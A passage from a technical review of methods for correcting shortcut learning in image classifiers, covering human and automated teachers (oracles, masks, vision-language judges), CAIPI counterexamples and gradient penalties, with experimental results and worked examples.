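| Full spectrum, background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

After the correction, the full-spectrum network's maps highlighted only the leaf, and often specific spots on it. The researchers could not get the colour network to ignore the background completely, however strong they made the penalty.

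The researchers had no test set without the shortcut, so they replaced the background in the images instead. The corrected network did better with both replacements, but by 6 points with one and 32 with the other, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The improvement in the maps is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the maps. The biologist's rule applied only to the background, so it could not correct a reliance on something irrelevant within the leaf.

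### How well people understand explanations

The biologist could reject the background because the maps made the network's reliance on it clear. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people learn a model's behaviour when explanations are partly wrong. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them curves, each overlaid with a heatmap. Participants predicted which of two classes a simulated classifier would choose for each curve. The class depended on whether one segment, covering 15% of the curve, contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made the segment hard to find without the heatmap.

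Each participant made 20 predictions with feedback on the classifier's actual choice, then 20 without. The researchers varied how much of the highlighted area overlapped with the true segment, from 100% to 55%, but kept the look of the heatmaps the same. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean accuracy without feedback | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
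| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

When the heatmaps were 70% correct, most participants did little better than guessing, and none scored above 75%. The comparison between 85% correct and perfect heatmaps was inconclusive, because accuracy with the 85% heatmaps could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 points lower to 2 points higher. Even perfect heatmaps helped only some participants, as one cluster scored well and another stayed near chance.

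Some participants predicted the classifier's choices accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it was using. Written rules may therefore be unreliable feedback, since people can use a pattern successfully without being able to name it. Participants' ratings of the explanations also couldn't replace a test, because they correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

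An expert judging follicles has an easier task in one respect, because she already knows the correct rule and only has to compare the explanation with it. The results are more relevant to a teacher who has to work out an unfamiliar shortcut from a series of maps. Still, an expert who sees a displaced heatmap has no obvious way to tell whether the explanation or the student is wrong.

The median participant in the experiment took 12 minutes and 18 seconds to judge 40 predictions and fill in a questionnaire, or at most about 18 seconds per prediction. At that rate, judging 1,000 images would take about five hours, though an expert who has to count cell layers might need longer.

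### Wrong verdicts and disagreement

In 2020, Schramowski and colleagues called for more research into the effects of wrong feedback. The simulated teachers in their computer vision experiments never made mistakes. Bender and colleagues argue that correction with counterfactuals should in principle be as robust to a teacher's errors as ordinary training is to wrong labels, because the teacher's verdicts are used as labels.

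This argument is more convincing for random errors than for systematic ones. Suppose a teacher judges 100 enlarged primordial follicles and accidentally accepts 10 as growing. The student gets 90 examples that contradict the rule that all large follicles are growing and 10 that support it. If the teacher believes the rule, all 100 examples support it, and the feedback strengthens the shortcut it was meant to remove.

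People may also be too ready to accept what a machine suggests. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a shift from people writing labels to people checking a model's labels. Checkers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the mental effort to disagree with it. The review is about annotation in general, but accepting or rejecting a counterfactual is a similar task, and a good explainer produces plausible images.

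Using several judges reduces random errors. If three people each independently misjudge 10% of images, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. The benefit disappears if they all make the same mistakes, as colleagues with the same training might.

Munir and colleagues have a more basic objection to majority votes, because disagreement often reflects real ambiguity or different experiences. They cite research in which annotators were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. A majority vote may then discard the judgement of the people who understand the content best. The objection is weaker for follicles, because the number of cell layers does not depend on the annotator's background, although some images may be too unclear to classify.

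### Feedback and trust

Schramowski and colleagues also studied how explanations affect trust, in an online survey of 106 people. The participants watched a simulated AI learn to classify black-and-white images of three by three pixels, but did not correct it themselves. An annotator supplied the right labels. The researchers had told the participants that an image is positive if both top corners are white. The AI was right on half of the first 10 images, about 70% of the next 10 and all of the last 10.

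One group saw no explanations, and the other two saw red dots on the pixels that supposedly influenced the AI most. The dots settled on the correct pixels, in the two top corners, for one of these groups and on the wrong pair for the other. Trust that the AI had learned the correct rule rose significantly by the end among people who saw correct explanations or none, but not among those who saw wrong ones, even though the AI's last 10 answers were all right. Correct explanations did not produce significantly more overall trust than no explanations. The participants could easily spot a wrong explanation because they knew the rule, which was very simple.

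Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, ran an experiment with a simulated system that detected objects in images. Participants who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not its accuracy improved in response.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) expands this experiment and adds two more. Participants who adjusted the boxes around detected objects rated the system as less accurate than those who only marked its answers as right or wrong. Believing that the system was learning from them made no significant difference. Participants in every group thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy stayed the same.

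In the two new experiments, participants edited lists of the words most relevant to a text's topic. This did not reduce their trust, and they thought the system was improving even though its accuracy was again constant. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from subjectivity, since a box is either right or wrong but the relevance of a word is partly a matter of opinion. The experiments also differed in whether they used images or text, so subjectivity may not be the only cause. In both settings, participants' sense of progress would have been a poor guide to when to stop correcting the system.

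### Setting up the judging

If the explainer produces realistic counterfactuals, the simplest question to ask a teacher is which class the altered image belongs to. It is better to hide the student's answer so that the teacher cannot just confirm it. The computer can compare the two answers afterwards. If only attribution maps are available, it is safer to ask which parts are irrelevant than which are relevant, unless the teacher is confident of knowing all the evidence. Once the same fault has appeared in many images, as it did with the gel, it is worth asking for a general rule. Someone should then check the rule on a varied sample before applying it to the whole dataset.

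The judges should be people who can reliably recognise the classes, even if they know little about neural networks. A short test on images with known labels can check this and may also reveal a shared misconception, such as the belief that every large follicle is growing. Teso and colleagues list further design principles for such systems, including that users should be able to undo their changes easily and see the effect of their feedback. They warn that people may stop giving feedback if it has no effect on the system.

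Two people can first judge the same sample of perhaps 200 images independently. If they mostly agree, each remaining image needs only one judge. If they often disagree, they should find out why before continuing, since the question may be unclear or the images ambiguous. A third judge can settle individual disagreements. The original verdicts are all worth keeping, because a majority vote doesn't show which images were difficult.

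The percentage of matching verdicts can overstate agreement, because two people who both accept nearly everything will usually match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When two of Baer and colleagues classified participants' descriptions of the classifier's rule, they agreed on 173 of 200 (86.5%), with a kappa of 0.745. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a description mentioned only the heatmap, but most of that agreement could have arisen by chance, so kappa was 0.841.

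Marked regions need a different measure of agreement, such as the area both people marked divided by the area at least one of them marked. If two people each mark 100 pixels and 60 of the pixels are the same, the result is 60/140, or 43%. Low overlap can mean that they disagree about the evidence or that one of them draws wider outlines, so it helps to look at the marked images before deciding that either person is wrong.

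## Using an oracle model or another automated judge as the teacher

Delzer and Bender generated about 4,000 counterfactuals for each dataset of 1,000 images. A person who spent 18 seconds judging each one would need 20 hours per dataset. A second classifier can judge them all in minutes and will give the same verdicts if another researcher repeats the experiment. Those verdicts are useful only if the second classifier does not rely on the same shortcut as the student.

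### The oracle rule

The explainer alters the original image x until the student assigns the result, the counterfactual x′, to the target class. The oracle model then classifies x′. If it also chooses the target class, x′ counts as a true counterfactual and the algorithm discards it. If it chooses a different class, x′ counts as false, and the algorithm adds it to the training data with the label of the original image. In 2025, Bender and colleagues wrote the condition for discarding x′ as f_O(x′) = f_S(x′), where f_O is the oracle and f_S is the student. The 2023 version of the method also added true counterfactuals to the training data, labeled with the target class.

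An oracle that relies on the cell layers still classifies the enlarged primordial follicle as "primordial", so the algorithm adds the image to the training data. If the explainer had added a second layer of cells instead, both networks would have classified the follicle as "growing" and the algorithm would have discarded the image.

*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) applies the same rule to datasets in which one class is rare, and counts each disagreement as a detected Clever Hans strategy. That inference holds only if the oracle is right. The disagreement also doesn't show which feature the student used, so someone still has to look at the images.

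The rule can go wrong even with a good oracle, because it ignores the oracle's answer on the original image. Suppose the oracle mistakes a blond woman in a hat for a dark-haired one. The explainer fades the copyright tag, and the student's answer changes to "not blond". The oracle also answers "not blond", as it would have for the original image, so the algorithm mistakes a false counterfactual for a true one and discards it. A developer can avoid this by skipping images whose originals the oracle misclassifies. The rule also works best with two classes. With three, the oracle might assign x′ to neither the original class nor the target class, and the algorithm would then add the image under a label that neither network predicts.

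An oracle can judge a counterfactual because it is an image, like those the oracle learned to classify. It can't classify an attribution map, which is a grid of scores. A developer could compare the student's map with a map of the oracle's decision, but would have to choose how much the two may differ. Two networks can also use different pixels for the same feature, or the same pixels for different features, such as follicle size and cell layers.

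### Where the oracle's knowledge comes from

In most of the experiments, the researchers knew the oracle was free of the shortcut because they had controlled its training data. For their 2023 tests on blond hair, Bender and colleagues selected 40,000 celebrity portraits in which the shortcut was equally common among blond and non-blond people. They set aside 4,000 for testing. The oracle learned from the full training set, and the student learned from a subset of 16,000 in which the shortcut was correlated with hair colour.

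The oracle reached 91% accuracy on the test portraits. Bender and colleagues suspect that its errors come from noise in the data, since some of the people are bald or wear hats. The student scored close to 100% on its own validation images but as little as 50% on the test portraits. A developer who compared the student's validation score with the oracle's test score would have wrongly trusted the student more.

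Delzer and Bender also trained their oracles on data with equally sized groups. They justify this by assuming that a human expert could accurately classify even members of the rare groups. In 2023, Bender and colleagues had no balanced data for the follicles and therefore no oracle, so they judged the counterfactuals themselves, in three rounds of 100.

### The circularity objection

Bender and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that anyone with the data to train a reliable oracle should use it to train the classifier instead, so they called the oracle unsuitable for real applications. Their results support this objection, because correction brought the classifier's accuracy closer to the oracle's, but the oracle remained more accurate.

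They still use an oracle mainly because it makes experiments reproducible. A researcher who has balanced data can withhold it from the student and measure how much a good teacher would help. This is a sound way to compare explainers or settings, provided readers treat the results as a best case.

An oracle teacher is less satisfactory for comparisons with methods that have no oracle. In 2025, Bender and colleagues argued that their method was at a disadvantage because its rivals received perfect group labels, but their own student received verdicts from a network trained on extra data. The method still improved the student when the shortcut and the class were uncorrelated in the training data. Bender and colleagues conclude that some of the gain must come from correcting other, unknown shortcuts, but it could also come from the oracle being better at the task because it was trained on more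 images.

Another possible reply is that the balanced data may exist but be impossible to share. A hospital might be unable to release its patients' images but willing to provide a network trained on them. The recipient could then use that network as the classifier, so the objection still applies unless something prevents this, such as the recipient needing a smaller network or the hospital keeping the network and offering only verdicts on images. If the hospital offers only verdicts, the recipient has to send it altered images of its own patients, which creates a new privacy problem.

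If such an oracle is available, asking it to label counterfactuals has an advantage over asking it to label ordinary images. When the shortcut has no exceptions in the recipient's data, the oracle's labels for ordinary images would mostly repeat the ones the recipient already has, while the counterfactuals supply the missing exceptions.

An oracle trained on data from a different source seems more promising. For the tissue images, a network trained at a third hospital, where healthy and cancerous slides have the same colouring, would be unlikely to associate colour with cancer. It might be too inaccurate on unfamiliar slides to replace the student, but still accurate enough to recognise healthy tissue as healthy after its colour has been changed. The experiments above do not test this, because each oracle was trained on images from the same collection as its student. An outside oracle could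 also have learned its own shortcut.

### Judging by mask or by type of change

Bender and colleagues also tested a teacher in 2025 that needs no second classifier. It uses a mask M that assigns +1 to each pixel showing the feature that defines the class and −1 to every other pixel. The teacher multiplies the size of the change at each pixel by the mask value and adds up the results:

s = Σ Mᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

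The counterfactual counts as true if s is positive, meaning that most of the change lies in the relevant region, and as false if s is negative.

Summing the changes gives large regions more weight. A picture in the Square dataset has 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096. Suppose the square covers 64 of them and its brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 0.5, which adds 32 to the sum. If the other 4,032 pixels change by 0.01 each, they subtract 40.3, so the teacher rejects the counterfactual even though the square has changed class. Comparing the average change in the two regions would avoid this.

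A mask also shows only where the image changed, so a meaningless scribble on the square would count as a true counterfactual. Follicle size is difficult for the same reason. Bender and colleagues published masks for the follicle images, but enlarging a follicle moves its cell layers, so much of the change may fall within the region the mask marks as relevant. Someone also has to provide a mask for every image.

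Bender and Morik reduce the work by judging each type of change only once. Their explainer, DiDAE, edits images along a fixed set of directions, so someone can label each direction in advance using metadata, such as the attribute list that comes with the celebrity portraits. Alternatively, a person can look at a cluster of counterfactuals for each direction and give one verdict for the whole cluster. With 10 directions, five students and 1,000 counterfactuals per direction for each student, this takes 10 verdicts instead of 50,000. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) lists this "pre-clustered" approach alongside human and oracle teachers.

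The saving depends on each direction changing the same feature in every image. If a direction changes hair colour in some portraits and eyebrows in others, a single verdict can mislabel thousands of images. DiDAE can find directions without labels, but these are the directions in which the images vary most, and they may not match any concept. It can also align the directions with known attributes, but if those include the shortcut, the developer already has most of what they need to create group labels.

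### How the teachers compared

In 2025, Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on the Square dataset: an oracle, a person, the mask-based teacher and one that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random. The correlation between the shortcut and the class was 0.6, and each teacher was used for one round of correction. The oracle improved the student most, and the person and the mask-based teacher also improved it. The random teacher reduced the student's performance to chance.

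The oracle's advantage over the person may be specific to this task. The class depends on whether the square's brightness is above or below 0.5, and a network can learn such a threshold more precisely than a person can judge it by eye. People might do relatively better when the class is something they recognise easily, such as a smile.

Bender and colleagues included the random teacher to check whether extra images help regardless of the verdicts. The result shows that verdicts matter but doesn't isolate the effect of extra images, because a random teacher also adds true counterfactuals under the wrong label. A student with a fairly weak shortcut probably produces many true counterfactuals, so random verdicts would mislabel many images. A better control is DiffAug, which uses the same diffusion model to create random variations of the training images. In a separate test on Square with a correlation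 of 0.96, DiffAug raised average group accuracy only from 51.1% to 54.9%, compared with 94.5% for correction with an oracle.

The 2023 comparison used the celebrity portraits, with a shift in overall brightness as a shortcut that held for every image in the student's data. Bender and colleagues report that the oracle, the human teacher and the SpRAy teacher, who judges clusters of changes, behaved similarly. This suggests that oracle experiments can predict what a person would achieve when the classes are easy to recognise. Neither comparison involved a class that only an expert can identify.

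A good oracle also does not guarantee a successful correction. Delzer and Bender made a version of the tissue data in which the healthy images came equally from both hospitals but 98% of the cancerous images came from one. Even with an oracle trained on balanced data, correction left the student's average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered its accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

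### Why shared errors matter more than the error rate

In both comparisons, every teacher except the random one was free of the shortcut. As an invented example, suppose a student produces 700 false counterfactuals and 300 true ones, and an oracle misjudges 9% of each kind, independently of the shortcut. The oracle correctly adds 637 of the false ones and wrongly adds 27 of the true ones, so 27 of the 664 added images, or 4%, have bad labels.

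If a different oracle shares the student's shortcut and misses 80% of the false counterfactuals, it adds only 140 of them. It also adds the same 27 true ones, so 16% of the added images have bad labels. The table compares these oracles with two less accurate teachers whose errors are independent of the shortcut.

| Teacher | False counterfactuals added | True counterfactuals added by mistake | Bad labels among added images | Counterfactuals accepted as true |
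|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% independent errors | 637 | 27 | 4% | 34% |
| 30% independent errors | 490 | 90 | 16% | 42% |
| Random verdicts | 350 | 150 | 30% | 50% |
| Shares the shortcut | 140 | 27 | 16% | 83% |

The teacher with 30% independent errors produces about the same share of bad labels as the oracle that shares the shortcut, but adds 3.5 times as many useful images. Sharing the shortcut also distorts feedback accuracy (last column), the share of accepted counterfactuals, which developers can use to decide when to stop. The correct figure here is 30%, but the oracle that shares the shortcut accepts 83%, so the student would seem to have almost stopped using the shortcut.

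An oracle's accuracy on ordinary images does not reveal whether it relies on a shortcut. On the follicle data, an oracle that looked only at size would be 82% accurate but would accept every counterfactual that changed only the size. Bender and Morik call the second network they used to check their counterfactuals an oracle, but it would also be useless as a teacher. They trained it to imitate the student, so it should inherit the student's shortcut.

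### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can judge an attribution map if someone turns the map into a picture and asks what the highlighted parts show. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) built such a teacher in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*.

1. An algorithm selects the training images on which the student is most certain, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn and lead to confident answers.
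2. It makes an attribution map for each image and divides the image into clusters around the areas that contributed most to the prediction.
3. A vision-language model, the critic, receives the image, the clusters, the correct class and a short description, written by a person, of how to recognise that class. It writes an assessment of whether each cluster covers something relevant.
4. A language model, the judge, turns the assessment into a yes-or-no verdict on each cluster. Its instructions include example assessments with verdicts from people.
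5. The rejected clusters form a mask, and further training penalises the student for relying on the masked areas.

In one test, the student had to recognise arthritis in knee X-rays. Koebler and colleagues added hospital tags to half of the X-rays of healthy knees but only 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. The selection in the first step worked well, since 56% of the selected images contained a tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images. They then tried three models as critic and judge. The table shows the average improvement in accuracy on the worst group over seven runs, with the standard deviation.

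| Model | Verdict accuracy | Improvement in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 ± 2 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 ± 6 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 ± 9 points |

The more accurate models gave larger improvements, although the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 overlap. Verdict accuracy here is the share of rejected clusters that contained part of a tag. It does not count tags that a model failed to reject, so a model could score 100% and still miss most of them. In the invented example above, missed shortcuts caused most of the damage.

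The improvement also depends on how the algorithm divides the image. When Koebler and colleagues replaced their clusters with segments that follow the outlines of objects, GPT-4o's verdicts remained 87% accurate, but the improvement fell to 11 points. The segments often combined the tag with part of the knee.

Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging to pick out the irrelevant clusters in X-rays and photographs of skin. The participants agreed with the model in 88% of cases. This is encouraging for obvious shortcuts such as tags and coloured bandages, but we can infer little from it about evidence that only a doctor could assess.

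The circularity objection is weaker for this kind of teacher. The critic could not identify which part of a knee mattered for the diagnosis, so it could not have replaced the student. It only had to recognise that a hospital tag is not part of a knee. However, the approach requires the shortcut to occupy its own region of the image, which Koebler and colleagues acknowledge is not always the case. They add that experts may find it hard to describe patterns they recognise intuitively.

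A vision-language model could also act as an ordinary oracle and classify counterfactuals. The objection would then apply again, because a model that can tell the classes apart could do the student's job. The student might still be worth correcting because it costs less to run or because its decisions are easier to explain. Koebler and colleagues give these reasons for using small specialised networks in medicine and manufacturing.

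### Do these models use shortcuts themselves?

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 multiple-choice questions about images with a misleading cue. In one, a person holding an umbrella might suggest rain even though the sun is visibly shining. The best of the 15 vision-language models they tested scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% that random guessing would give.

These figures exaggerate the problem because Yang and colleagues built the set from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They also generated new images with the same cues. OpenAI's o3, which was not used to choose the questions, scored 50.0% on these images, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so current ones may do better.

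Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about two points. Further training on some of the generated images produced a larger gain. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues it had not seen in training, but reduced its overall performance by 14%.

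Yang and colleagues' method for building the set also tested how well GPT-4o could diagnose shortcuts. They gave it 11,225 of its own errors and asked which came from a misleading cue. It selected 1,717, but human annotators confirmed only 194, or 11%. False alarms did little harm here because people checked every case. In a correction loop without human review, the same rate would mean about eight unfounded corrections for each justified one.

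Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (*SPELUNKA*, 2026) looked for unwanted associations in CLIP and similar models, which score how well an image matches a text. Their method ranks a set of images by how well they match a word, then checks which features are more common at the top than in the whole set. When one model, AIMv2, ranked portraits by how well they matched "good", smiling faces were over-represented at the top. For the word "person", the share of portraits showing Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher at the top than in the whole set. Of 15 such associations they could check on another collection of portraits, 14 went in the same direction. A judge built on such a model might mistake a change of expression for a change of class.

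A biased model can still be useful if its errors cancel out. Parent and colleagues record the contents of each image with a captioning model, which also makes mistakes. Suppose it mentions a smile in 70% of the pictures that contain one and 10% of those that don't. If smiles are 20 percentage points more common at the top of the ranking, the captions will show a difference of (0.7 − 0.1) × 20 = 12 points on average, which is too small but has the right sign. This works because the method compares two sets of captions and the proof assumes the same error rates in both. A correction loop instead turns each verdict into a label or a mask, so a consistent bias directly enters the training data.

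### When to automate the feedback

Developers can test a candidate judge for a particular shortcut before using it. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures a vision-language model's reliance on a cue with pairs of edited images. In one test, the misleading edit adds a sentence to the picture denying that an object is present, and the control edit adds a sentence confirming that it is. The model's reliance on the text is its error rate on the misleading images minus its error rate on the controls, so a model that is wrong on 35% of the misleading images and 10% of the controls has a reliance of 25 points. The subtraction removes errors caused by editing the image at all. For a follicle judge, the misleading edit could change a follicle's size without changing its layers, and the control could make a similar edit that leaves the size consistent with the class.

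This test works only if someone has already thought of the shortcut. People can check a sample of the judge's verdicts without knowing which shortcut to look for, and the sample should include counterfactuals that the judge accepted. In the invented example, 50 accepted counterfactuals would include about nine false ones if the oracle made independent errors, but about 34 if it shared the shortcut.

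Automated feedback is reasonable under the following conditions:

- **The judge learned from suitable data.** The shortcut should not go along with the class in its training data. If the developers do not know what the shortcut is, a judge from a different source is safer than one trained on the student's data.
- **The judge is accurate on the explanations themselves.** High accuracy on ordinary images is not enough, because counterfactuals often combine features that are rare in ordinary data.
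- **The question suits the judge.** A classifier can say which class a realistic image belongs to. A mask or a vision-language model that judges regions can work for a tag or a bandage, but is unlikely to catch a shortcut such as follicle size.
- **There is a reason not to use the judge as the classifier.** It may be too expensive to run, available only for verdicts, or able to recognise irrelevant evidence without being able to do the student's task.
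- **There are too many verdicts for people to give.** The follicle researchers judged 300 counterfactuals in total. At 18 seconds each, that is an hour and a half of work, much less than it would take to build and check an oracle.

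## Correcting the model with marked input regions

A rationale marks which parts of an input should or should not matter for its label. If a part should not matter, a developer can add training examples that break its correlation with the label, or leave the data unchanged and add a penalty to the training objective for depending on that part.

### Adding altered copies

CAIPI changes the data. Teso and Kersting start with some labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and repeat the following steps.

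1. An algorithm chooses an example from the pool, usually one the student is unsure about.
2. The student predicts its class.
3. LIME scores the parts of the example, such as words or image patches, and the teacher sees the few that influenced the prediction most. LIME relies on random samples, so Teso and Kersting run it 10 times and keep the parts that come up most often.
4. The teacher corrects the label if the prediction is wrong. If the prediction is right, the teacher marks any highlighted parts that are irrelevant.
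5. For each marked part, the algorithm makes several copies of the example. It alters that part in every copy and leaves everything else, including the label, unchanged.
6. The student trains again on all the labelled examples, including the copies.

If the teacher marks three words and the algorithm makes five copies for each, one correction produces 15 new training examples, which Teso and Kersting call counterexamples. Unlike counterfactuals, they do not have to look realistic or flip the student's prediction.

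The algorithm can fill the marked part with random values, switch it to an alternative value, or copy the value from another training example of the same class. Copying doesn't help when the shortcut has no exceptions, because every example of the class has the same value. Teso and Kersting also suggest waiting a few rounds before showing explanations, since an untrained student's explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may confuse the teacher.

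The clothing experiment described earlier tested this method. One altered copy of each picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. Five copies raised it to only 85.8%, about the same as the 85.3% that Teso and Kersting got with a penalty on gradients.

A second experiment used a puzzle from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). Each picture is a five-by-five grid of coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule is enough to separate the classes, so the labels can't show which one the student should learn. Teso and Kersting chose one rule, marked pixels that were irrelevant to it, and checked whether the student moved towards that rule.

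The result depended on the type of classifier. The copies had little effect on a linear classifier that spread its weight over many features. Another, which used as few features as possible, relied more on the top-row rule at first but moved clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections favoured it. Corrections of this kind can fail if training does not push the classifier to drop features it doesn't need.

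In the third experiment, the student classified posts from an online forum as atheist or Christian. With corrections, its explanations agreed better throughout training with a list of relevant words produced by a feature-selection algorithm. This is evidence only that the explanations were more plausible. In all three experiments, the teachers were programs that never made mistakes.

### Training on the foreground alone

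When a rationale marks the relevant region, the developer can change the data in a simpler way, by removing everything else, and train the student to classify what is left. This is the sufficiency objective in VisFIS, a set of four objectives that Ying, Hase and Bansal introduced in 2022.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) apply the VisFIS objectives to image classifiers. For the sufficiency objective, they keep the object, replace the other pixels with an average background, and add the cross-entropy on the resulting image to the usual loss. Cross-entropy is the standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the labels.

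The uncertainty objective instead hides the object and trains the student to give every class the same probability. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the student's probabilities and a uniform distribution. Dembinsky and colleagues hide the object behind a circle because a shirt-shaped hole, for example, would still reveal the class.

Sufficiency discourages shortcuts less directly than CAIPI's copies do. A copy with a randomised shortcut makes the student wrong if it relies on the shortcut, whereas a picture with no background only requires the student to classify the object without it. A flexible network could in principle learn to use the object when the background is blank and the shortcut otherwise. Even so, when Dembinsky and colleagues tested the four objectives, sufficiency was the most effective against shortcuts outside the object.

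### Penalising the gradient

Ross and colleagues leave the data alone and change the loss. Their annotation is a mask A, in which Aₙⱼ is 1 if part j of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the cross-entropy, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and ŷₙₖ is the student's probability for that class. The second term adds up the log-probabilities of all the classes, takes the gradient of this sum with respect to each input part, and penalises the squared gradient inside the mask. The third is weight decay, a standard penalty on large values of the network's parameters θ. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

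Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked better than probabilities. The two-class case suggests why. If p is the probability of one class and s is the score behind it, the slope of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), while the slope of the summed log-probabilities is 1 − 2p, which is zero only when the student is exactly undecided. For a student that is 99% sure, these slopes are 0.0099 and −0.98. A penalty on the probability would therefore almost vanish for confident predictions, including those that are right for the wrong reason.

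The loss makes irrelevant gradients small rather than making relevant ones large, because nobody knows how large a relevant gradient should be. Ross and colleagues used a soft penalty instead of deleting the marked parts, since people can mark the wrong ones. Examples without a mask add nothing to the second term.

One test of the method used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. With the squares masked, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as the ordinary network reached on digits without squares.

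On the coloured-pixel puzzle, the network always learned the corner rule when trained without masks, and masks on the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. This took masks for about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset. When every training batch included masked examples, 50 masked examples in total were enough.

Ross and colleagues also propose a method for when nobody can supply a mask. It trains a network, masks the parts of the input with the largest gradients, and trains another network not to rely on them. Repeating this produces several networks that rely on different evidence, and an expert chooses among them. On the digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy. In some cases the last networks started using the squares again, so the expert still has to look at each one.

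### A linear example

An example with two features shows what the penalty does. Suppose x₁ is the true feature, x₂ is a shortcut, and the label y is +1 or −1. In the training data, x₁ is always equal to y and x₂ to 2y. The shortcut's values are larger to represent a cue that is easier to learn.

The student's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its sign gives the predicted class. The gradient of the score with respect to the shortcut is just w₂. With squared error in place of cross-entropy, to keep the arithmetic simple, and a weight decay of 0.01, training minimises

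(1 − w₁ − 2w₂)² + 0.01(w₁² + w₂²) + λ₁w₂²

A student with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 and one with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5 both fit every example perfectly, so the labels can't distinguish them. Weight decay favours the shortcut because it needs a smaller weight to produce the same score. The table shows the solution for different penalties. The last column is the score on a new input whose label is +1 but whose shortcut feature is negative (x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2).

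| λ₁ | w₁ | w₂ | Score on a training example labelled +1 | Score when the shortcut is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.60 (wrong) |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.33 (wrong) |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.46 (right) |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 (right) |

The student gets the new input right only when the penalty exceeds 0.03, three times the weight decay. A weaker penalty reduces the student's reliance on the shortcut but doesn't change its answer. All four students fit the training data almost equally well, so validation data with the same shortcut would not show that the first two had failed.

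CAIPI's copies have the same effect here. If every training example gets a copy with the sign of the shortcut reversed, the two squared errors are (1 − w₁ − 2w₂)² and (1 − w₁ + 2w₂)². They add up to 2(1 − w₁)² + 8w₂², so the copies act as a penalty of 8w₂² on the shortcut's weight, and the best value of w₂ is exactly 0.

### Setting the weight

Developers normally use validation accuracy to choose a setting like λ₁, but that accuracy is misleading when the validation data contain the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty are about equally large. In their test, setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

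If λ₁ is far too large, the network does no better than guessing. This doesn't happen in the linear example, because w₂ applies only to the shortcut. In a neural network, the same parameters process the shortcut and the real evidence, and giving the same output for every input reduces the penalty to zero because the input gradients are then zero.

### Zero gradient, same shortcut

For a linear student, the gradient describes the effect of a feature completely. For a neural network, it describes only what happens very close to a training example. Suppose the shortcut takes just two values, −1 and 1, and the student's score is

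f = (3x₂ − x₂³)/2

The score is 1 when the shortcut is 1 and −1 when it is −1, so the student classifies every training example correctly. The slope with respect to the shortcut is (3 − 3x₂²)/2, which is 0 at both values. The gradient penalty is therefore zero even though the student uses only the shortcut.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows a milder version of this with a small network and two features. After training with the gradient penalty, the decision boundary ran parallel to the shortcut's axis at every training point but curved in between, so changing the shortcut could still change the answer. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

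They also prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models with adjustable smoothness. Even if the gradient is zero at every training point, changing the shortcut has a small effect on the output only if the model is very smooth. But smoothing also applies to the true features, so it can stop the student from learning a complicated but correct rule.

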